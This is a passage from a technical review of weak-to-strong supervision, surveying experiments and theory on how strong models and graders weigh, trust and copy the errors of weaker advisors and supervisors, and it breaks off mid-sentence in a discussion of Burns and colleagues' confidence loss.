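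That last test comes closest, but GPT-4.1 was not really stronger than the classifier on this task. The percentages imply that, without any label, it was right on 215 of the 441 messages (48.8%), slightly fewer than the classifier's 219. On 146 of the 222 messages the classifier got wrong, GPT-4.1 also chose the same wrong category without seeing the classifier's label.

The classifier's real mistakes misled GPT-4.1 more than random ones did. When GPT-4.1 saw the classifier's wrong labels, the number of those messages it got right fell from 48 to 25, or by almost half. With randomly chosen wrong labels on the other messages, the number fell from 167 to 150, or by about a tenth. This fits Kawada and Kellis's finding that models more readily accept errors they are prone to make themselves. But the messages the classifier got wrong were also harder for GPT-4.1, so it may simply have been less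 sure of its answers there. Either way, tests with random errors may underestimate how often a strong grader will accept a weak grader's real errors.

The experiment can't show whether the classifier's labels would have helped overall, because GPT-4.1 never saw the correct ones. GPT-4.1 was wrong on 52 of the 219 messages that the classifier got right. The correct labels would have had to fix at least 23 of those 52 mistakes, even if they caused no new ones, to make up for the 23 correct answers lost to wrong labels.

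## Experiments in which an advisor's reliability must be learned

A grader may work with a weak model whose accuracy no one has measured. If the grader sometimes finds out the true answer, it can estimate the accuracy from the weak model's record. If every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start, the Bayesian estimate is (right labels + 1)/(all labels + 2). After three right labels out of four, the estimate is 67%, and the next yes/no label has a weight of 0.69 in log-odds, compared with 1.10 for a stated accuracy of 75%. After 75 right labels out of 100, the weight is 1.07.

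When reliability must be learned, checking a label takes time or money but can also improve later decisions. The weak model's record can stop being relevant if the model changes or the new items are of a different kind.

### Scenarios with a computable best decision

Chu and Huang (2026) built 324 scenarios for *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, in which a model makes three consecutive decisions while working with an imperfect partner. Depending on the scenario, it can rely on the partner, check its work, help it or do without it. The prompt gives all the costs and probabilities, but the model has to infer from the results how good its partner is. Because the rules are fully specified, the researchers could calculate the expected cost of every action and check whether the model chose the one with the lowest.

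In one scenario, the model must complete a job in domain X, then one in domain Y, then another in X. In each domain, the partner has a 70% chance of being good. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 30%. The model can delegate a job for free and see whether the partner succeeds, or pay for a backup that always works but reveals nothing about the partner. Failures cost 4, 8 and 12 on the three jobs, and backups cost 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability in X. If it does, the partner is equally likely to be good or bad there.

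The partner succeeds on the first job with probability 0.72, so delegating it costs 4 × 0.28 = 1.12 on average. A success raises the probability that the partner is good at X from 0.70 to 0.875, and the possible reset lowers it to 0.725. Delegating the final job then costs 3.18 on average, less than the backup costs. After a failure, delegating the final job would cost 5.88, so the model should buy the backup. The result in Y doesn't matter in either case.

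The expected cost over all three jobs is 6.63 if the model delegates the first job and 7.54 if it buys the backup. Delegating therefore saves 0.91, of which 0.68 is the immediate saving and 0.23 is the value of learning about the partner.

The table shows how seven models did. The last three columns cover special sets of scenarios: pairs of different histories, cases in which the model should not buy a test, and cases in which it should accept a higher cost now to learn about its partner.

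| Model | Best decisions | All three decisions best | Both histories right (of 36) | Unneeded tests bought (of 32) | Paid to learn (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 36 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 35 | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 29 | 13 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 34 | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 31 | 29 | 1 |
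| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 29 | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 30 | 21 | 0 |

If the researchers' program could not read an answer, it counted as an error and the scenario ended. This happened often enough with DeepSeek and Qwen that their scores partly reflect how they formatted their answers.

### Noticing evidence and acting on it

The paired histories test separately whether a model knows when to change its action and whether it chooses the best one. The two histories in each pair have the same earlier actions but differ in the evidence or in the rule for how the partner behaves. The best next action changes in 31 pairs and stays the same in five. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its action in all 36 pairs, but chose the best action in both histories in only 31 of them.

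In one pair, the model has hired a partner under a default contract and receives the result of a quality check. It should keep that contract after a pass and switch to a more expensive one that rewards performance after a failure. Sonnet and Gemini chose the performance contract after a pass and a guaranteed contract, which is even more protective, after a failure. They were right to choose more protection after a failure than after a pass, but they chose too much in both cases.

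Most models also bought too many tests. In the 32 scenarios where testing was not worthwhile, the seven models bought 108 of a possible 224 tests. In the 42 scenarios where a test was worthwhile, they skipped only 21 of 294. Of the 108 unneeded tests, 61 had no expected value even before the fee, because no result would have improved the later decisions. Others were useful but not worth the fee. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced later costs by 0.046. A grader with this habit might keep checking a weak label when no result could change the grade.

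The same models often missed information they could have got by choosing their work differently. In a route-planning scenario, reserving two advisers' routes costs 1.837 at first, compared with 1.860 for following one adviser. But reserving both reveals only whether at least one route worked, so the model learns less about each adviser. Over all three rounds, the expected cost is 9.282 for reserving both and 8.681 for following one. Sonnet chose the immediate saving in 14 of 15 such cases. Seven of these tasks also had a version that offered the information as a separate audit, and Sonnet bought the audit every time.

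Working out the partner's reliability was apparently not the main difficulty. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang compared the models' decisions after identical histories, with and without giving them the exact probabilities implied by the evidence so far. With the probabilities, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones. Across all seven models, 18 of the 396 decisions with readable answers improved and 10 got worse. Some of these changes may be random, because each model answered only once in each condition. Qwen seemed to gain the most, going from 12 fully correct scenarios to 20, but only two of its improvements remain if both answers must be readable.

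### Learning from a longer record

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, tested models over a series of eleven escape games without giving them probabilities for their teammates' reliability. Three copies of a model played with a scripted fourth agent. Checking a teammate's puzzle cost a coin, and proposing a wrong password was fatal. Chen compared each model with a version that had no memory of earlier games.

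When the scripted agent was always right, the four more capable models made about 60–85% fewer checks with memory than without it. Claude Opus 4.6 made 1.3 checks per game with memory and 4.9 without. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely differed, with 5.7 and 6.2. After the scripted agent made mistakes, the more capable models checked more again. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly checked that agent, while the two Claude models checked the whole team.

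The timing of mistakes mattered as well as their number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the scripted agent after two consecutive early failures, but only 24% when the two failures were far apart, which is about the share expected if it checked every agent equally. These averages include games before the second of the widely spaced failures, which probably explains part of the difference.

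Smaller models can have trouble even identifying the best source. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) gave models the histories of four peers and checked whether they picked the most reliable one. On difficult science questions, it reports that frontier models did so more than 85% of the time and Qwen3 4B and 8B 40–52.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People need feedback too. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that participants who learned the right answers followed historically helpful AI advisers 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Participants who did not learn the answers followed helpful advisers 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%.

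Unlike a single-prompt test, an experiment with a series of decisions can show whether a model forms its own estimate of a source's reliability, revises that estimate when conditions change, and gives up a sensible amount to get information. A model that gives a stated accuracy exactly the right weight in a single prompt might still never check whether the figure is true.

A wrong action in a long task can come from bad inference, bad arithmetic or bad planning. Chu and Huang score only the action, so a model with a poor estimate can still get full marks. In single-prompt tests, such as Guo and colleagues' test of stated accuracy, researchers can change one number, keep everything else fixed and measure the shift in log-odds. One could combine the two approaches by showing a grader a record of past weak labels and their outcomes, varying how many were right, and measuring how far the next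 label moves the grade.

### Debates with weaker models

In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. They usually get no feedback on who was right, so a strong model has to judge a weaker one by its arguments. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (*Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, 2025) ran such debates with GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all now old models. Answering MMLU exam questions alone, the models scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% respectively.

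A panel of two Llamas and one Mistral scored 51.8% by majority vote before debating and 43.6% after. Three Llamas also got worse, from 61.6% to 57.8%, so the weaker member probably accounts for only part of the mixed panel's loss. Two GPT-4o-minis with one Mistral lost 2.0 points, which is within the noise. Across the debates, models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Telling them they would earn a payoff for each correct answer did not help. Results on arithmetic word problems were mixed, and several panels improved.

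Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, separated the effect of a weaker peer from the effect of debate itself by comparing a panel of two strong models and one weak one with a panel of three copies of the strong model. On questions that require combining several facts, Gemma 3 12B debated with a Qwen 7B model that was 10.8 points less accurate. After one exchange, the share of wrong answers that Gemma corrected was 9.67 points higher with Qwen on the panel than without it, and the share of right answers that it abandoned was 9.25 points higher. Gemma's accuracy rose by only 1.17 points.

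These figures imply that Gemma was initially right on about 45% of the questions. At the same rates, the accuracy of a model that started at 80% would fall by about 5.5 points, because it would have far more right answers to abandon. But such a model would probably defer less often. In three comparisons on mathematics, weaker peers raised the correction rate by an average of 7.33 points and the rate of abandoned right answers by only 0.76 points, perhaps because the models could check the solutions.

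Stronger models seem better at resisting a group that is wrong. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected a wrong consensus 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0%, compared with 3.6% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Debate also failed to help on a grading task. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) had small models judge whether solutions were right, with a reference answer available. The best panel of different models scored 84.52%, compared with 87.81% for its strongest member alone. A debate among three copies of that member scored 87.04%, so debating alone does not explain most of the mixed panel's loss. The researchers suggest that a right/wrong verdict gives models little to discuss, so a confident wrong verdict can spread.

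### A reliability memory outside the strong model

A developer can keep advisors' records in a separate system instead of relying on the strong model to remember them. Feng, Huang and Poria (2026) tested this in *BaRe-Mem*, with Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 as the strong models and the same six advisors for each, most of them smaller. The system uses the strong model's internal activations to represent the question and each answer numerically. It then predicts whether an answer is right, based on how well its source does on similar questions, the content of the answer, and a constant.

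Once someone has verified an answer, the system records +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, then updates the weights in its prediction:

new weights = old weights + gain × (outcome − predicted outcome)

The gain is larger when the system is less certain, so early outcomes count for more. In the simplest case, with a single weight that starts at 0 with variance 1, the first three gains are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Two right answers raise an advisor's estimated reliability from 50% to 66% and then to 72%, and a wrong one then lowers it to 59%.

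BaRe-Mem uses these estimates in two ways. It makes the strong model pay less attention to the answers of less reliable advisors, and it decides whether the strong model should consult them at all. Let T be the reliability of the most reliable advisor on this question and κ the strong model's estimated accuracy alone. Let ρ be its accuracy with good advice, and δ the accuracy it loses from bad advice. The system consults the advisors if

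T × (ρ − κ) ≥ (1 − T) × δ

When ρ is 85% and δ is 20 points, a strong model that is 66% accurate alone should consult if T is at least 51%. A strong model that is 80% accurate alone should consult only if T is at least 80%.

The researchers replaced a growing share of the advisors' answers with fluent but wrong ones. The table shows accuracy on the harder of their two collections, which covers commonsense, general knowledge, science, reasoning and language.

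| Strong model and method | 0% misleading | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no advice | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, advice without memory | 69.8% | 65.6% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, memory, always consults | 75.6% | 72.1% | 69.5% | 65.2% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, full BaRe-Mem | 76.1% | 72.8% | 71.6% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| Phi-4, no advice | 63.4% | 63.4% | 63.4% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
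| Phi-4, advice without memory | 65.8% | 62.4% | 57.9% | 52.5% | 48.3% |
| Phi-4, memory, always consults | 71.3% | 68.4% | 65.6% | 61.8% | 52.0% |
| Phi-4, full BaRe-Mem | 71.2% | 68.5% | 66.8% | 65.3% | 65.0% |

Without the memory, both models were less accurate with advice than alone once a quarter of the advice was misleading. Most of BaRe-Mem's gain came from weighing the advisors better when little of the advice was misleading, but the option to ignore advice mattered most when all of it was. Qwen3-14B consulted the advisors on 90% of questions at first and on 21% at the end. On the easier collection, the memory made less difference to Qwen3-14B, raising its accuracy from 76.6% to 77.7% when no misleading answers were added.

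Some advisors were weak only on some tasks. On one set of reasoning problems, Phi-4 scored 23.9% alone, while the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen scored 45.6%. An average over all tasks would hide this advantage, but BaRe-Mem can learn it because its estimates depend on the question. In a separate test, BaRe-Mem chose which of several models should answer each part of a question. When every answer was checked against the truth, it completed 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points more tasks than a system that only counted each model's past successes.

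The comparison with unaided advice is somewhat uneven, because BaRe-Mem learns from verified answers that the other method never receives. About 170 verified questions were enough to produce clear gains, though. The memory also uses the content of an answer, so some of the improvement may come from recognising good answers instead of good advisors.

The estimates were also too high for very poor sources. When all the advice was misleading, the advisors were almost never right, but the system put their reliability at about 20%. In the simplest case, the estimate for an advisor that is always wrong settles at 16%, because the formula assumes some random noise in every outcome. The overestimate did little harm here, since the system stopped consulting the advisors on most questions. It would matter more on a yes/no grading task, where a grader could get nearly every item right by reversing the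 verdicts of an advisor that is almost always wrong.

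## What theory predicts about training on weak labels

Fine-tuning on weak labels rewards a student for reproducing all of them, including the wrong ones, yet students often outperform their supervisors. Several theories try to explain this, and in most of them the student's advantage depends on which of the supervisor's errors it can fit.

### The Bayesian puzzle

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski (2025) states the puzzle in Bayesian terms in a post also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*. Suppose the strong model has many hypotheses about what produces the labels. If it is stronger than the weak model in every respect, one of those hypotheses should be the weak model itself, which predicts the labels better than the truth does. With enough labels, the strong model should learn to imitate the weak one.

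One reply is that the student starts out favouring the truth. EleutherAI, a research group, suggests that the labels are better evidence for the weak model's heuristics than for the truth, but that the student's prior favours the truth. A prior can only delay imitation, though. Suppose the weak model is wrong on 10% of items and the student considers two hypotheses. Under the first, the labels are true answers with random slips 10% of the time. Under the second, they are exactly what the weak model's heuristics produce. The second hypothesis predicts every label with certainty, so each label adds an average of

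0.9 × log(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log(1/0.1) = 0.33

to its log-odds. A student that initially favoured the first hypothesis by a million to one would reach even odds after about 43 labels. Fine-tuning is not exact Bayesian updating, so the number itself means little, but any fixed prior loses to enough labels.

Demski's own reply is that the student may not have the second hypothesis. Demski's first example was a supervisor undecided between a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. Labels sampled from it one at a time are a mixture of heads and tails, and a student may have no hypothesis that fits the mixture. A reader objected that neither coin behaves that way, so it seems unfair to expect the student to have such a hypothesis. Demski answered that training labels are separate samples, and gave a better example. If 10% of a supervisor's samples are misaligned, the student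 needs a hypothesis that mixes good and bad behaviour in those proportions to imitate it. A student with only the hypotheses "aligned" and "misaligned" will settle on "aligned", which fits the samples better. Demski adds that this picture probably understates the role of gradient descent.

Demski also compares the student to someone who reads a textbook full of typos but considers only grammatical sentences, and so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. But such a reader might still treat typos as random noise and reproduce them at the same rate, an argument Demski finds compelling and confusing. Whether the student repeats the errors in its labels seems to depend on how we choose its answer. If it gives the right answer a 90% probability on every item, it is wrong 10% of the time when we sample from it, but never when we take its most probable answer.

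Demski expects the effect to disappear when the student is strong enough to model its supervisor's errors and has enough labels. The proposed remedy is to treat each label as weak evidence and to limit the combined influence of all the labels. For example, if the first label adds 1 to the log-odds of a hypothesis and each later label adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 2. If every label added the same amount, however small, the student would still end up imitating its supervisor. Demski acknowledges that the formal details are unfinished.

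### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give conditions under which the student must beat its supervisor. The task is to predict a number, such as an essay's score. Write f for the true values, w for the weak model's predictions and s for the student's, and let d(a, b) be the average squared difference between a and b. The theorem is

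d(s, f) ≤ d(w, f) − d(s, w)

The student's error is at most the weak model's error minus the misfit, which is the student's remaining disagreement with the weak labels.

The theorem assumes that the predictors available to the student form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This is true if the developer trains only a final linear layer on fixed features. The theorem also assumes that the truth is in the set, and that training finds the member of the set closest to w.

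The proof starts by moving the student a small fraction t of the way from s towards f. By convexity, the new predictor s + t(f − s) is also in the set, so it can't be closer to w than s is. With E for the average over inputs, this means

d(s, w) + 2t × E[(f − s)(s − w)] + t² × d(s, f) ≥ d(s, w)

Subtracting d(s, w), dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero shows that E[(f − s)(s − w)] is not negative. Writing f − w as (f − s) + (s − w) and squaring gives

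d(w, f) = d(s, f) + d(s, w) + 2 × E[(f − s)(s − w)]

The last term is at least zero, and dropping it gives the theorem.

If the weak model's error is 0.30 and the trained student's disagreement with it is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. If the set contains every linear function of the student's features, the last term is zero and the student's error is exactly 0.20. In that case, the student inherits the 0.20 of the weak model's error that its features can express and drops the 0.10 that they can't.

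The bound has extra error terms when labels are limited or the truth lies slightly outside the set. These terms shrink as the number of labels grows and the student's features improve. The gain was close to the misfit in tests on artificial data, molecular properties, essay scores and French reviews.

The theorem also suggests choosing, among students of different weak models, the one with the smallest weak error minus misfit. On a data set about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, this rule picked the best of eight students. But that student's error was 1.07, above the simple bound of 0.90, so the extra terms mattered. On another data set, the rule picked a student with an error of 5.00 when the best had 3.84.

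### Why disagreement is not always good

The theorem concerns the disagreement that remains after the student has fitted the labels as closely as it can. So adding noise to the student's answers would increase disagreement but wouldn't guarantee a gain.

It also matters that the student can learn the true labels. Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the better one supplied the labels and the worse one learned from them. The labels were then nearly true, so the student's disagreement with them measured how much less accurate it was than its teacher. The same thing happened when they kept the larger model as the student but cut its pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. With so little data, the larger model had learned worse features than the smaller one.

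In the theorem, the student's disagreement with the weak labels helps because of a geometric property that classification lacks. If a weak grader is wrong on 30% of yes/no items and the student disagrees with it on 10% of all items, the student's error rate can range from 20%, if it overrides only wrong labels, to 40%, if it overrides only correct ones.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a condition under which a classifier overrides mostly wrong labels. Suppose many items with wrong labels have close neighbours with correct ones, such as paraphrases of the same text, and the student usually gives neighbours the same answer. It can't then copy a mistake without also getting some of the correctly labelled neighbours wrong, which raises its training loss. For a student that always treats neighbours alike, a simplified form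 of their bound is

student error ≤ disagreement + label error × (1 − 1.5c)

where c measures how well the two groups connect. Any sizeable share x of the correctly labelled items must have neighbours that make up at least a share c × x of the wrongly labelled ones.

They tested this on film reviews with a crude supervisor that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse was true. A student that also counted words could fit these labels perfectly by copying the rule, but it would then do no better than the supervisor. They instead trained a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of a text.

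On negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4% in five runs. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student up to 35%. The estimates of c were 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, and a tighter version of the bound predicted an improvement only for the negative reviews. The student's features therefore determined whether it could copy the rule, and even good features did not help with both kinds of review.

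### Limits on accuracy and calibration

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove limits in both directions for classifiers that output probabilities. They measure error and disagreement by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Their first result is that the student's error differs from its supervisor's by at most

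C × √disagreement

where C is a constant. A student that disagrees very little with its supervisor can therefore be only slightly better. Yao and colleagues point out the resulting tension, since training minimises the disagreement that any improvement requires. The bound equally allows the student to be worse, so disagreement makes a gain possible without guaranteeing one. For certain regression problems, they also prove a version of the misfit theorem with KL divergence in place of squared error.

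The second result concerns calibration, which a grader needs if it is to weigh its own opinion against a label. For a yes/no task, the average gap between the student's confidence and its accuracy differs from the supervisor's gap by at most

√(1 − exp(−disagreement))

A disagreement of 0.01 between student and supervisor is about the divergence between probabilities of 70% and 63%. At that level, the average errors in their confidence can differ by at most 0.10. If the supervisor's confidence is off by 0.15 on average, the student's is off by between 0.05 and 0.25, so a student that closely imitates an overconfident supervisor will also be overconfident.

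The researchers tested these predictions on small GPT-2 and Pythia models that judged which of two responses was less harmful. Better supervisors produced more accurate students. With more passes over the weak labels, students became less accurate but better calibrated, moving towards their supervisor on both measures, because the weakest models in this experiment were also the best calibrated. The largest GPT-2, trained on labels from the smallest, eventually fell below the smallest model's accuracy of 90.95%.

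### Using weak labels only to identify the task

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) gives a more pessimistic view of plain training on weak labels. It treats a pretrained model as a mixture of "concepts", or ways of responding, such as the style of an ordinary assistant or a pirate. The weak model responds with the right concept but carries it out badly. Its labels may be noisy (right on average, with random errors) or biased (wrong in a consistent direction).

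For biased labels, they prove a lower limit on the student's average squared error. Let η be the strength with which training holds the student near its starting point. The error is at least

(1/(1+η))² × weak model's squared bias + (η/(1+η))² × starting model's squared bias

plus a further term that is never negative. With η = 0, the student inherits all of the weak model's squared bias. With η = 1, it keeps at least a quarter of each model's, and more labels don't lower the limit. With noisy labels and η = 0, the student's estimate is right on average, so the noise only means that it needs more labels.

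This result is consistent with the misfit theorem. Somerstep and colleagues assume that the biased weak model is a linear function of the same inputs the student uses, so the student can reproduce the bias exactly. The misfit is then zero, and the theorem guarantees no gain.

Their alternative uses the weak labels only to show the strong model what kind of answer to give. A developer puts several weakly labelled examples in the strong model's prompt, has it answer new questions, and fine-tunes it on those answers. In one example, Falcon 7B answered in pirate style that John Wayne had played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. GPT-3.5, with other pirate answers in its prompt, kept the style and correctly named Paul Newman. In the theory, the influence of wrong concepts shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows, though more slowly if the weak model is worse.

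They compared this refinement with two methods from Burns and colleagues, using GPT-4o mini as the student and Llama 2 7B as the supervisor. In the first method, bootstrapping, a model of intermediate strength learns from the weak model and then teaches the strong one. For the second, they used a stand-in for an extra loss term that favours the student's own confident answers. GPT-4o rated the students' answers to a small set of factual questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

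| Method | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Stand-in for the extra loss term | 7.92 | 2.38 |

On maths problems, plain training on weak labels often made GPT-3.5 worse than it was without training, while refinement made it better. GPT-4o mini gained little even from refinement. Somerstep and colleagues argue, sensibly, that a student should have to beat the untrained strong model as well as its supervisor. PGR doesn't include this requirement, so a student can have a high PGR and still be a worse grader than the same model with a good prompt.

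Refinement assumes that the weak model's mistakes don't resemble another concept the strong model has already learned. Style and factual accuracy are easy to separate, but a grader's errors may not be easy to separate from its correct judgments. If a weak grader tends to pass long solutions, a strong model can pick up the rule "pass long solutions" from examples, and more examples would make that rule easier to recognise.

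### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

If a student inherits only some of its supervisor's errors, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one. Suppose supervisor A has a squared error of 0.20, of which the student's features can express 0.18, and supervisor B has a squared error of 0.40, of which they can express 0.05. If the student can represent the correct labels, its error will be 0.18 after learning from A and 0.05 after learning from B. A might be a grader that consistently overrates long answers, and B one whose scores vary for no reason that the student can detect.

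Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, develop this idea for squared error and students that are linear in their labels, such as a linear layer on fixed features. In the simplest case,

student error = error with true labels + part of the supervisor's error that the student can express

In two example cases, the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. With several supervisors, the weights that make their combined labels most accurate can be far from the best weights for the student. Leaving aside the error it would make even with true labels, the student's error with those accuracy-maximizing weights can exceed the achievable minimum by any factor. This happens when a supervisor's errors are large but mostly of a kind the student does not reproduce. Weighting by accuracy nearly excludes that supervisor, although the student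 should rely on it.

Developers can't tell which supervisor is best from unlabelled data alone. Li and Cai construct two scenarios with the same inputs, supervisors' labels and trained students, but different true answers. In the first, supervisor 1 has an error of 3.25 and its student 4.25, so the student is worse than its supervisor. In the second, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, so the student is better. For supervisor 2, the two scenarios are reversed. A developer can't tell the scenarios apart without some true labels, however many students they train. This is a problem for methods that judge supervisors by how often they agree, in addition to the problem of correlated errors.

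A modest number of true labels can be enough to choose good weights. With m supervisors and n true labels, the expected increase in error from imperfect weights is at most v(m − 1)/n, where v is an upper limit on the labels' mean square. For five supervisors, 400 true labels and v = 1, the bound is 0.01. It doesn't depend on the student's size, but it assumes that the supervisors' and students' predictions are known exactly across all inputs.

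In Li and Cai's test with artificial supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they had structure. All the experiments used synthetic data, and the theory covers full fine-tuning only as a linear approximation. Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy and value diverge in practice, but they cite Goel and colleagues' finding that gains from weak supervision depend on how the two models' knowledge differs as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

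### Random and systematic errors

These theories make different assumptions, but they broadly agree that random errors tend to average out and that a student learns the systematic errors it can represent. Suppose two weak graders are each right on 75% of solutions. The first makes mistakes at random, so the best prediction of its labels gives the correct verdict a 75% probability on every solution. A student that learned this and chose the more probable verdict would always be right. The second grader is wrong on exactly the solutions that use an unusual method. A student that can recognise unusual methods will predict this grader's labels perfectly and be right 75% of the time. The first student would have a PGR of at least 1 and the second a PGR of 0, although their supervisors are equally accurate.

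Lang and colleagues point out that a weak model's label is typically a fixed function of the input, so its mistakes aren't strictly random, and asking again gives the same mistake. The effect on the student depends on whether the mistakes look random given the features it uses. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) describes both cases in a linear model, where the student copies its supervisor's errors on the patterns the supervisor has learned and filters out noise in the rest. Patterns that the supervisor can't represent at all limit how good the student can become.

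The number of weak labels also matters. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student with the same capacity as its supervisor. The student can still outperform the supervisor, but in many cases only if the number of weak labels falls within a range. Below that range it learns too little, and above it the student also learns the supervisor's noise. The paper cites a large study of language models in which adding labels from a weaker model eventually removed the gain.

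The gain can be large under favourable conditions. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses simple two-layer networks in which the student's error shrinks as the square of its supervisor's. Cutting the supervisor's error to a tenth would cut the student's to about a hundredth. In the same networks, the gain is smaller or absent with other targets or stopping times.

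The theories don't settle whether a wider gap between the two models leads to more copying or less. A stronger student usually has better features for representing the truth, but it may also have better ones for its supervisor's mistakes.

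## Fine-tuning experiments: how far students copy their supervisor's errors

Burns and colleagues ran the first of these experiments with language models and found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. But the students' gains were smallest on the task most like grading, and they almost disappeared when the researchers made the supervisor's labels trivial to imitate.

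### The original experiments

The researchers used base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. To measure PGR on each task, they trained the supervisor on half of the labelled data and had it label the other half.

| Task | What the student predicts | PGR with plain training | PGR as the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|---|
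| 22 language datasets | Yes or no, on questions about science, ethics, sentiment and other subjects | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the gap is small | Falls |
| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot responses people preferred | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Changes little |

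Plain training did worst on reward modelling, the grading task. Accuracy there ranged only from about 60% to 72%, so a PGR of 0.1 is at most roughly one percentage point. Burns and colleagues leave open why plain training did so poorly on this task. Passing labels up through models of intermediate size helped in chess but not in reward modelling.

Training first on the text of the chatbot responses, without the preferences, raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4 when the researchers also stopped training at the point of highest accuracy on the true labels, but finding that point requires the true labels.

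### How often students repeat a mistake

Students agreed with their supervisors on a large share of test questions, often noticeably more than the supervisor's own accuracy. On a yes/no task, this means that a student repeated more wrong labels than it overrode correct ones. Burns and colleagues also measured agreement separately for questions the supervisor got right and questions it got wrong. Write w for the supervisor's accuracy, a for the share of its correct labels that the student matches, and b for the share of its wrong labels that the student matches. Then, on a yes/no task,

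student accuracy = w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − b)

The paper shows these rates only as plots, so this example uses round figures in the plotted range. Suppose the supervisor is 60% accurate, and the student agrees with it 90% of the time when the supervisor is right and disagrees 30% of the time when the supervisor is wrong. The student then scores 54% + 12% = 66%. Per hundred questions, it makes 6 errors by overriding correct labels and 28 by matching wrong ones.

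The weak labels didn't necessarily cause all 28 of those errors. Suppose the same model, trained on true labels, would be 85% accurate and would still miss 10 of the 40 questions that the supervisor got wrong. Then only about 18 of the 28 errors come from the weak labels, and the other 10 are on questions that both models find hard. Copying would still explain most of the gap between the student and its 85% ceiling, and the student's PGR would be only 0.24.

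If the supervisor were 90% accurate, the same rates of agreement would make the student less accurate than its supervisor, at 81% + 3% = 84%. A student therefore has to become more selective about when it disagrees as its supervisor improves, or it will introduce more errors than it corrects.

Larger students agreed less with their supervisors on all three kinds of task. On the language datasets, agreement fell especially sharply where the supervisor was wrong. This surprised the researchers, because a larger model has more capacity to fit its training labels. They suggest that it may be hard for pretrained models to fit the errors of smaller ones, at least when fine-tuning data are limited. But some of the drop would occur even if the students had trained on correct labels, because a larger model answers more questions correctly and so shares fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The trend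 is good evidence that copying did not get worse with size in these experiments, but weaker evidence that large models resist bad labels.

Students also seem to learn the task before they learn the mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy in reward modelling often rose and then fell well before the student had finished one pass through the data. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised PGR by about 0.05 in reward modelling and 0.15 on the language datasets. This decline resembles the theoretical result that too many weak labels can remove the gain.

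A student that gives wrong answers may still represent the right ones internally. On some of the language datasets, the researchers fine-tuned a model on weak labels, then used true labels to train a linear classifier on its internal activations. The classifier was 78% accurate, compared with 72% without the fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning the model on true labels instead gave 82%.

### Rewarding the student's own confidence

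To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, an extra training term that favours the student's own answers. It is equivalent to replacing each weak label with

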